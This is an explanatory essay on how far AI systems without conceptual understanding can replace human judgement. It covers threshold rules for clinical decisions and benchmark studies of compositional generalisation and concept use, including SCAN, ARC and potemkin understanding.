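# How far AI systems without conceptual understanding can replace human judgement, and what happens to outcomes

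## What understanding and judgement mean here, and how delegation is tested

Hospitals, courts, government agencies and firms use computer systems to make or steer decisions that once depended on a person's judgement. In breast screening, for example, a clinic must decide from a woman's scan whether to call her back for further tests, and software can give the scan a risk score before any doctor looks at it. Delegation means letting a system make such a decision, or steer it so strongly that the person in charge rarely changes it.

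Whether the software understands what a tumour is, or only responds to image patterns that tend to go with one, is a separate question from whether women fare better or worse when the clinic relies on its score. People tend to treat the two as one question, but the answer to the first doesn't settle the second. A home pregnancy test has no concept of pregnancy, yet it works well because the chemistry behind it hardly varies between users. A doctor who understands cancer can still do more harm than good if she calls back so many healthy women that the anxiety and needless biopsies outweigh the benefit of the cancers she finds.

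### A definition of understanding that a test can use

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and some think it requires consciousness. For testing, it is enough to define conceptual understanding as the ability to apply a concept correctly to new cases that fit the concept but differ in their surface features. A tester can check for this by taking cases the system gets right and changing details that should not matter, such as the make of a scanner or the wording of a question. The answers should stay the same. She then changes only details that do matter and checks whether the answers change.

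One correct answer cannot establish this. The same case, or a near copy, may have been in the system's training data. Or the system may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers in the data at hand but is not the concept the task is about. Suppose the developers took most of their cancer scans from a specialist hospital whose machine prints a small label in the corner of each image. Software that detected the label would score very well on new scans from the same collection, even if it had learned nothing about tumours. A correct definition is also weak evidence, since a system may produce one and then misapply it. Researchers therefore test whether language models (systems trained on text to produce text) can use concepts as well as explain them.

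The label trick fails when the software is used at a clinic with a different scanner. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it is used on. Shift can also hurt a system that has learned something real about tumours, for instance when the new clinic's patients are much younger. But a shortcut makes the failure hard to foresee, because the problem doesn't show up in the original scores.

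In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) argues that however much data goes into training, some situations will remain outside it, and AI cannot yet deal with them reliably. She illustrates this with a *Sesame Street* storybook, an example taken from a paper by Deb Raji and others. Grover tours a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world, then goes through a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. The comparison fits any system that learns from a finite collection of data. How badly a particular system handles such situations has to be measured, which Mitchell does not attempt in this essay, a memorial talk.

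A system can also go wrong without a shortcut or a shift when it predicts a proxy target, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about. The clinic wants to find cancers that would go on to harm the patient, but developers train the software on the clinic's records, which contain positive biopsies or past radiologists' decisions to call patients back. Software that predicted those decisions almost perfectly would reproduce the radiologists' mistakes along with their skill.

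### Judgement as putting a value on outcomes

Judgement ordinarily means deciding what to do in a particular case when no fixed rule settles it, which includes weighing what is at stake. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use the word only for the weighing, that is, for assigning each outcome a value. They separate it from prediction, which estimates how likely each outcome is. On their account, a machine could predict without any grasp of what is at stake, provided that somebody else supplied the values.

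Medicine has a formula for putting the two together. Let p be the probability that the woman has cancer, b the net benefit of acting if she has it, and c the cost of acting if she does not. Acting brings an expected benefit of p × b and an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. The clinic should act when the benefit is larger, and rearranging gives the threshold rule:

p > c / (b + c)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the rule to clinical decisions in the 1970s. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same rule as 1/(1 + B/H), with B in place of b and H in place of c. B is the difference treatment makes to a patient with the disease, and H is the harm it does to a patient without it.

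The same prediction can justify different decisions, depending on the values assigned to b and c. According to Wu, Alagoz and colleagues, doctors have traditionally used a threshold of 2 percent to recommend a biopsy after a mammogram. By the rule, that puts b at 49 times c, so finding one cancer is worth 49 needless biopsies. Suppose 1,000 women each have a 3 percent chance of cancer, and a biopsy never misses one. Testing them all finds 30 cancers and leads to 970 needless biopsies. With c at 1 and b at 49, the benefit is 1,470 and the harm is 970, so the biopsies are worth doing. With b at 19, the threshold rises to 5 percent and the benefit falls to 570, while the harm is still 970, so the clinic should not do the biopsies.

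The 970 needless biopsies are false positives, cases where someone acts when action is not needed. A false negative is a failure to act when action is needed. Any threshold for acting implies a judgement about how bad one error is compared with the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20 percent, which means he counts a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) evaluates a breast cancer classifier at thresholds from 5 to 30 percent for sending a sample to expert review or a confirmatory tissue test. A 5 percent threshold treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and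 a 30 percent threshold treats it as about 2.33 times as bad. Software with a built-in cut-off therefore contains a value judgement, even if nobody at the company or the hospital is aware of it.

Whose values should go in? *Decision curve analysis revisited*, which derives the same rule, describes the weighing as typically subjective, different from one clinician to the next and from one patient to the next. Djulbegovic and colleagues build this into the formula. In their version the threshold is

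(V × H) / (R × M)

where H is the harm of treatment, R the proportion by which treatment reduces the harm of the disease, M the harm of the disease untreated, and V the weight that this patient puts on treatment harm relative to disease harm. Take H as 0.02, R as 0.5 and M as 0.4. A patient who weighs both harms equally should accept treatment above a 10 percent probability of disease, and one who dreads the treatment harm twice as much should hold out for 20 percent.

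Patients can be badly wrong about the probability, however. Radiology Business reported a survey in which patients put the cancer risk of one category of low-risk finding above 32 percent, when the real figure is between 0 and 2 percent. For the next category up, they estimated more than 41 percent, when the real figure is between 2 and 10 percent. These patients are still the authority on how much a needless biopsy would bother them, so the survey is a good argument for the economists' division of labour, in which the machine supplies p and the patient supplies b and c.

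The division is not always so clean. The classic rule assumes that the probability of disease and the stakes are independent, but Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that in many clinical problems they are not. A recurrent blood clot, for example, is both the diagnosis and the harm that treatment exists to prevent, so a doctor who includes it in both the probability and the stakes counts it twice. They propose treating the underlying condition as certain and setting the threshold on the risk of the event instead. Before the calculation starts, somebody has to notice that the problem is of this kind, and somebody has to list the options. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a choice between withholding treatment, testing further and treating at once. That choice needs two thresholds, which depend on the reliability and risks of the test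 as well as on the treatment.

### Judgement as commitment to the world

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) used "judgement" in a broader sense. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk on his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguished two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculative rationality at which computers excel. Judgement is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and must be appropriate to the situation. He argued that AI would produce world-changing reckoning systems, but that nothing in AI as people then conceived it came near to judgement.

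By this standard, a machine that works through the threshold rule is still reckoning, even with good values for b and c. Judgement would include seeing that something about this patient makes those values wrong for her, and answering for the decision afterwards. Smith denied that machines have judgement because nothing is at stake for them. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he wrote that a system must not only tell right from wrong but "must care about the difference". He concluded that people should use a system without judgement only where they are prepared to take responsibility for every category, inferential step and piece of data in it. He feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgement, and that they would come to expect only reckoning from one another. The first fear is close to Daniel Dennett's warning about ceding authority to tools beyond their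 competence.

Smith published the book before language models came into wide use, but Mitchell thinks his verdict still holds. The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) reports that Güven Güzeldere, who researches AI and consciousness, told a symposium that he saw language models as fulfilling Smith's critique, not outrunning it. Mitchell and Güzeldere both knew Smith and were speaking in his honour. A larger difficulty is that it is unclear what a system would have to do to show that something mattered to it, so better performance could never count against Smith's claim.

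In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023) grants that Smith's standard may suit a definition of intelligence, but objects that it is highly idealised and gives much less guidance than he supposed on when to deploy a system. People often fall short of it too, as Smith admitted. So people's capacity for judgement does not settle whether a person should make a given decision. One would have to know how often people judge well, what happens when they don't, and whether that is worse than what happens when the machine errs. Smith also did not specify how to tell tasks that need judgement from those that need only reckoning. Pamuk finds a possible boundary in the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, on which political decisions call for judgement and purely technical ones do not.

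That boundary is hard to apply to the screening clinic, because each decision to recall a patient combines a mostly technical reading of the scan with a threshold that depends on disputed values. On deployment, though, Pamuk has the stronger argument, since a patient whose tumour is missed doesn't benefit from the reader's capacity to care. Smith's demand for responsibility still stands despite her reply, because someone has to choose b and c and answer for them. A hospital or a court that has to choose between a person and a machine can hardly avoid comparing their errors, although Pamuk herself allows that framing the question this way may be a symptom of the calculating habit Smith feared.

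### What a fair test of delegation needs

A test needs a human baseline. Software that misses one cancer in ten, for example, would miss fewer than the doctors it replaced if they miss two in ten. The baseline should come from the people who would otherwise decide, working with the time and information they normally have.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) carefully compares how well language models and people predict the success of new ventures. The researchers chose thirty American technology ventures that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had the models rank them by expected success. All thirty had launched after the models' training data ended, and the fundraising was still under way, so no model could have seen the results. The models were compared with 346 experienced managers, recruited online, and three investors with MBA training. The best models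 clearly outperformed the people. According to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the best human results picked the more successful venture in three out of five comparisons, when guessing would be right about half the time. This is strong evidence about prediction, but only for one kind of venture and against people who may never have backed one. Nobody in the tournament had to decide whether to invest, which also depends on how much the investor can afford to lose.

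The tournament compares AI-alone with human-alone. Most hospitals and courts use a third arrangement, human-with-AI, in which a person sees the system's recommendation and makes the final decision. Its results can't be inferred from the other two, because a doctor might dismiss the software's correct warnings and accept its mistaken ones, and then the pair would do worse than either alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for comparing all three. For each case, researchers randomly choose whether the decision-maker receives the AI's recommendation, and a human makes the final decision either way. Because the choice is random, a difference in decision quality between the two groups of cases shows what the recommendation contributed. The method can also assess AI-alone, although no system decides a case unaided in such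 a study. Researchers can use it to assess decision rules that the study never used, and to learn when to give decision-makers the recommendation and when they should follow it.

Such designs came late to the field. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on people making decisions with AI assistance. It compared the tasks, the kinds of assistance and the measures of success, and concluded that researchers needed common frameworks to build on one another's results.

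The measure of success matters most, and agreement with experts is a poor one. If radiologists make the right call in 80 percent of cases and software agrees with them in 95 percent, the software's accuracy could be anywhere from 75 to 85 percent, depending on who was right when they differed. Researchers can find out only by learning what happened to the patients. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore judge a decision against the baseline potential outcome, which is what would have happened to the person if the decision-maker had not acted. Researchers can often observe this by waiting to see what happens to a patient the clinic sends home, but they cannot observe what a defendant jailed before trial would have done if released.

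## Combining known parts in new ways: the SCAN experiment and its successors

Some cases are new only in how their parts are combined. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even on hearing it for the first time. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this is because people build thoughts out of parts according to rules, so anyone who can form the first thought can form the second. A neural network learns by adjusting the connections between simple units until its outputs match its training examples, and it could learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were not plausible models of the mind. Many researchers tried to prove them wrong, with results that *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) calls inconclusive.

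The dispute is over compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. It matters for delegating judgement to AI because hospitals and benefits offices keep encountering new combinations of familiar circumstances.

### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument with an experiment. They built a miniature language called SCAN, in which a system must translate a command into a sequence of actions. SCAN's 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation.

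| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of the recurrent network, which was then the leading design for machine translation. Each network read a command word by word and produced the actions one at a time. The results depended almost entirely on which commands the researchers held back for the test.

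The best network trained on a random four-fifths of the SCAN commands got 99.8 percent of the remaining commands right. Another network got about 93 percent right after training on only 4 percent of the commands. But with a random split, the pieces of nearly every test command appear across the training set. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8 percent.

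The third kind of split came closest to Fodor's thought experiments. The training data contained "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every sort of combination. On commands such as "jump twice", the best network scored 1.2 percent. When "turn left" was the command that appeared only on its own, the best score was 90.3 percent. The networks did better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the training answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while the action for "jump" occurs only in the answer to "jump" itself.

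A network that has seen only "jump" alone arguably has no reason to treat it like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added a few combined "jump" commands to the training set. Eight of them raised the score to 38.3 percent, and 32 raised it to 88.4 percent. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not need dozens of examples for each new verb. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) reached the same conclusion with training and test splits that only rearranged familiar words.

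### Two ways past the failure

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, solved SCAN without training a model. They gave a version of the language model GPT-3 eight examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones, and 14 examples of how to translate commands. For example, the model split "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translated these in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. On the SCAN test with longer action sequences, it scored 99.7 percent. With the same translation examples but without splitting the commands, it scored 16.2 percent.

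SCAN had been public for years by then, so the model's training data may have included it. But memorised examples would have helped with or without the splitting, so they can't easily explain the gap.

The researchers did part of the composing themselves. They chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every kind of command, and a script expanded the model's shorthand into full action sequences. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) notes that eight splitting examples are enough because SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules. The result also depended on the model, since two other versions of GPT-3 scored 76.0 and 60.7 percent with the same prompt. Even the best model made 13 errors, and in seven of them it treated "after" as "and".

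Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead. They gave a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, 100,000 short lessons. Each lesson had its own invented rules and a few worked examples, followed by new combinations to translate. Because the meanings of the words changed from lesson to lesson, the network could not rely on memorising them and had to learn to work them out from the examples. For SCAN, they used a simpler version of this training that shuffled the meanings of existing words. On the "jump" test, the error rate was 0.22 percent, compared with 99.27 percent for the same type of network with ordinary training.

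The researchers also tested people, whose abilities earlier authors had mostly taken for granted. Twenty-five participants studied 14 examples in an invented language, in which "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for "three times", and then answered ten new instructions. The participants were right 80.7 percent of the time, and the network 82.4 percent. Some of this similarity was built in, because the researchers had mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at roughly the rate people made them. Still, the human score shows that people are less reliable at this than assumed in the thought experiments.

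The meta-trained network got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on three types of new sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni explain that the method works when a new lesson resembles the training lessons. The network used no outside tool, so its success can be credited to the model itself, but only for the kind of novelty it had practised in training. Lake and Baroni present this success as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and it does refute the claim that neural networks *cannot* be systematic. It does not refute the weaker claim that they *need not* be, because the same type of network failed without the special training.

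### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025 attention had moved to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested several of them on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

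Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had room to write more. When the researchers supplied the solution method for two of the puzzles, the models still failed at about the same size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked solutions to the larger River Crossing puzzles.

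Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the models had lost marks on impossible puzzles. Long answers could also exceed the models' output limits. Lawsen estimated that 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models write, are enough to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks in Tower of Hanoi, and he quoted a model that stopped early "to avoid making this too long". When he asked instead for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, the models he tried were highly accurate.

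The objection that some puzzles were impossible is correct, but it does not explain the failure on the puzzle with three pairs, which has a solution. The output limit explains less, because most models collapsed before nine disks, when a full answer would still have fit well within the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models ended their answers too soon. He also ran few trials, and writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from its training data.

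The two sides tested different tasks. Shojaee and colleagues asked the model to produce every move itself, so small slips add up. A system that got each move right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, would finish the 1,023 moves for ten disks in only about 36 percent of attempts. Lawsen tested whether a model could write a program for a computer, which does not make such slips. Lawsen's test is more relevant to someone who needs the puzzle solved, provided that the model can run its program. The results of Shojaee and colleagues are a better guide to a system that must carry out a long procedure unaided, although the puzzle sizes at which these early-2025 models failed are weak evidence about current models.

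### What newer tests add

A single score can combine results for several kinds of novelty. In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) generated over five million short problems about the relative positions of objects, and varied each kind of novelty separately. Language models did fairly well when the wording changed, but worse when the chain of reasoning grew longer or when invented words replaced "left" and "above".

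The position of the new part can matter too. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine pairs of facts, for example that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. They then taught the models 2,000 new facts. The models could often use a new fact as the first in a pair but not as the second. The experiment covered only one unusual design, which reuses the same layers, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language models.

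Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, object that SCAN makes composition too easy because its commands already name the actions and their order, and the actions barely affect one another. In practice, parts often interact, as when two drugs that are each safe alone harm a patient who takes both. In their alternative, TranSGrid, a model must find a series of moves that turns a 6 × 6 board of digits into a target board. Moves shift rows or columns or rotate small blocks, so a later move can undo part of an earlier one.

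The largest of seven transformers trained on 30 million examples solved 79.6 percent of ordinary test puzzles but 55.3 percent of the TranSGrid set, which includes many puzzles whose moves largely cancel out. It solved 15.8 percent of the hardest third, although most of those puzzles were longer than any in training. Puzzles of five to eight moves give cleaner evidence because their length was well within the training range, and the model solved 54.3 percent of them.

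When Qi and colleagues kept the moves to separate parts of the board, the overall score rose to 78.4 percent, which is good evidence that interaction between the moves caused the difficulty. When they imitated SCAN by supplying every move except the last, the score rose only to 65.3 percent, and it came close to the ordinary level only if the model had eight tries. All seven models were small and trained for this one task, so the scores do not measure how well large language models would do.

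Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, look for the ability to combine known parts in the harness rather than in the network. A harness is software that controls what text a language model receives at each step and can run code the model writes. In the harness they favour, a long document stays outside the model. The model writes a program that cuts the document up, sends the pieces to fresh calls of a language model and combines the answers. Each call then handles a short, familiar kind of problem, even when the whole task is new. This resembles the splitting of SCAN commands, except that the model decides how to split the task.

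On eight demanding benchmarks, mostly involving long documents, the model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 points alone, 46.1 with the harness and 58.5 after training to use it. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B, scored 22.6 alone but only 15.3 with the harness, which it had not been trained to use. So the harness helps only if the model is good enough to operate it. The training drew on practice tasks that a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed after seeing examples of each benchmark, so the gain from 46.1 to 58.5 shows little about wholly unfamiliar kinds of problem.

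Zhang and colleagues also strung together tasks that the trained model could already do. Given the selected tasks one at a time, it solved them 97.5 percent of the time. If errors were independent, it would complete four in a row about 90 percent of the time, but in one continuous session it did so only 55.2 percent of the time. After further training to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh call, the rate rose to 77.5 percent.

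### From a test score to a deployed system

An insurer that buys a claims system buys a model together with its prompts, software and permission to run code. A score for the model alone may greatly underestimate or overestimate how well the whole system performs, and even a score for the whole system may no longer hold once the vendor changes any part of it.

A compositional test can give the insurer a useful warning if it holds back the right cases. Suppose the company plans to add a new type of cover, subject to all its existing exclusions and time limits. The new cover is like "jump" in SCAN, and a test on randomly chosen past claims would reveal almost nothing about how the system will handle it. The insurer could write claims that combine the new cover with each existing rule, add some with longer chains of conditions and some where two rules interact, and see which the system gets wrong.

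The insurer could not learn from the test how often such claims will arrive. If 2 in 100 claims involve a new combination and the system gets all of those wrong and the rest right, it will be 98 percent accurate. To compare the system with a clerk, the insurer would still need the clerk's results on the same claims. Every SCAN command also has a right answer, whereas a new combination of circumstances in a claim may be one that nobody considered when writing the insurer's rules, and then somebody has to decide what the rule should be.

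## Tests of whether models use the concepts they can explain

Language models define most concepts well but sometimes fail to use them correctly, even though people tend to assume that anyone who can define a concept well can also use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but when asked to write in that scheme, it chose words that do not rhyme. When asked about those words, it correctly identified them as not rhyming.

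The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. Unlike SCAN, which tested whether a network could use a known word in new combinations, these tests check whether a model can use a concept it has just explained.

### Why an exam works for people

An exam can test understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept can answer all of them correctly.

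They also give a formal definition. Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f marks each string in X as valid or invalid, and g is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a smallest set of strings such that, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

if f(x) = g(x) for every x in S, then f = g

The guarantee covers only interpretations that people might hold. A model could agree with g on every string in S and still differ from it on other strings, which are called potemkins. An exam written for people is therefore a valid test of a model's understanding if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

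Even without that condition, a model that gets 95 percent of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95 percent of similar questions right. But people also infer from a student's score that the student understands the material, and a model's score doesn't support that inference unless the condition holds. This is one reason to test medical models with patients as well as on exam questions.

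### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked the models to define each concept, and the models did so correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then gave them three tasks that required using the concept. In classification, the model decided whether an example fit the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. In generation, it produced an example that met set conditions, such as a game in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy. In editing, it changed an example to make it fit or not fit the concept, for instance by filling in a missing section of a haiku.

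| Task | Average failure rate after a correct definition | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generation | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The paper reports an average of 0.55 for classification because it doubles the error rate, so that 1 is the score expected from guessing. The table gives the error rate without doubling, so guessing would score 50 percent.

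The main weakness is that the researchers did not give people the same tasks. They show failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they report no human failure rate. Some of the material looks hard. For one set of examples, behavioural scientists had to judge which psychological biases appeared in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. People can also recite definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues allow for this by adding correctly classified examples to the keystone, and found that passing this longer test made further success only modestly more likely.

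Another test does not require a human baseline. The model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate conversation whether that text is an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 about 30 percent. The most consistent models were o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, which contradicted themselves in at most 2 percent of cases. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 often misused the concepts, failing 39 percent of the generation tasks and 52 percent of the editing tasks.

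### An ARC puzzle, step by step

Concepts such as the sunk cost fallacy appear widely online, so a model's training data probably includes many worked examples. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by giving each puzzle its own rule. The solver sees a few demonstrations, each with a grid of coloured cells before and after some change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive digits in place of the colours people see, such as 1 for blue and 2 for red.

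Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a puzzle that works like this simplified version:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 3 4 | 3 |
| Demonstration | 2 2 5 8 8 | 5 |
| Test | 1 4 6 | ? |

The solver compares each row with its result and notices that only one cell remains. It then looks for a rule that selects that cell in both demonstrations. "Keep the colour in the middle" fits both, so the answer to the test is 4. The answer counts only if every cell in the grid is correct.

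That is the rule the puzzle's designers intended, and OpenAI's o3 produced it in the study. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced a different rule, which takes the second smallest of the values that occur least often, or the only one if there is just one. In the first demonstration, 1, 3 and 4 each occur once, and the second smallest is 3. In the second, only 5 occurs once, so the rule gives 5. Both rules give 4 on the test, so a score based on answers alone cannot distinguish them. If the first two cells of the test row swap places, making it 4 1 6, the intended rule gives 1, the middle colour, but Claude's rule still gives 4.

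### Right answers and intended rules

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. To separate the two, Beger and colleagues asked models for a rule along with each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple test grids built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They classed a rule as intended if it captured the designers' concept, unintended if it fit the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them.

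With the grids given as text, o3 got 77.1 percent right, compared with 73.0 percent for people in an earlier study. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2 percent, although Claude's score rises to 72.5 percent if answers in the wrong format are accepted.

The rules o3 gave cast doubt on its lead. In the run that scored 77.1 percent, nearly a third of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent for people. When o3 could also run Python code, its accuracy was 75.6 percent and the share was about 27 percent.

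The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules behind 19 percent of people's correct answers, for which participants wrote something unclear or nothing useful. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91 percent of the rules they could classify were the intended ones. The earlier study also collected no rules for people's wrong answers.

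A stated rule also does not prove how the model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues found that in more than 90 percent of cases, the stated rule matched the grid the model produced. This makes it less likely that the models invented the rules afterwards, but it remains possible. Classifying the rules also required judgement. Four annotators independently classified a sample, and each pair agreed on about 85 percent of the rules.

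When the tasks were given as images instead of text, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6 percent without tools and 29.2 percent with Python. Yet according to the study's data, about 30 percent of o3's rules were the intended ones even without tools. The models often had the right idea but got the answer wrong because they misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Accuracy therefore understated their grasp of the concepts in images, although it had overstated it in text. People worked only from images, so o3's lead over them comes from comparing its results on text with theirs on images.

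### A larger set of puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator for new puzzles of the same kind. It combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", for example, it might draw a hollow rectangle, select the objects within it and turn them green. The resulting dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 100 puzzles for each concept, 1,600 in total, and each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts identified them in 97 percent of cases.

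The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the test inputs right on the new puzzles, compared with 86.7 percent on the original ConceptARC. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new puzzles no harder than the old ones, so they suspect that some models had seen the originals.

Qwen solved at least one test input in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. Occasional slips in drawing the answer cannot explain this gap, because a model that had every rule right and slipped on one grid in twenty would still solve all ten inputs in about 60 percent of the puzzles.

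Qwen scored highest on finding the centre, at 83 percent, and lowest on counting (33 percent), "same and different" (36 percent) and ordering (40 percent). The low counting score may be a poor measure of Qwen's ability to count. Qwen scored 91 percent on counting in the original set, where the answer is typically a separate bar. In the new set, the count appears as coloured stripes laid over the input grid, which may be a less familiar format.

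The researchers also compared the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers a model produces while processing a puzzle. They compared each puzzle with one that had the same label and one that had a different label, and counted how often the list for the same-label puzzle was closer. Chance would give 50 percent. At the layer of Qwen where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73.4 percent when the label was the action, such as moving or recolouring, and 64.5 percent when it was the ConceptARC concept. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for actions was still 71.6 percent, so visual resemblance does not explain most of the effect.

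Qwen groups a puzzle about moving objects inside a box more with other puzzles about moving than with other puzzles about insides. This is evidence of a general abstraction, though a different one from the concept the designers had in mind. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody has yet altered these internal states to see whether the answers change. Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that others could reproduce the results. The strongest commercial models might do much better.

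### Potemkin tests on newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested commercial models by applying the potemkin method to ARC. From the same demonstrations, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge which of five new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. When tested in the ordinary way on 400 public ARC puzzles, five models scored 63 to 89 percent, but they passed all five tasks on only 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles. On 50 puzzles made by the team, the models passed all five tasks on 1 to 8 percent.

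Part of the drop occurs because failures on five separate tasks add up. A follow-up gives better evidence by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task, using the same rules with ten new sets of examples. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20.

The paper also reports that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed in only 21 percent of cases on the public puzzles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a correct program will necessarily disagree with most wrong answers. It still shows that the model was usually not applying one mistaken rule consistently.

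The models had most trouble spotting mistakes made by people. On the team's own puzzles, they accepted between 47 and 71 percent of the wrong answers that team members had produced or designed, and in most cases far fewer of the computer-generated ones. This matters to anyone planning to use a model to check staff work, because staff mistakes also tend to look plausible.

PotARCin has no proper human baseline either. Two or three team members tried the ordinary version of each new puzzle, and the team kept the puzzle if at least one of them solved it. The models generally ran at low reasoning effort, so these scores are not the best they could achieve.

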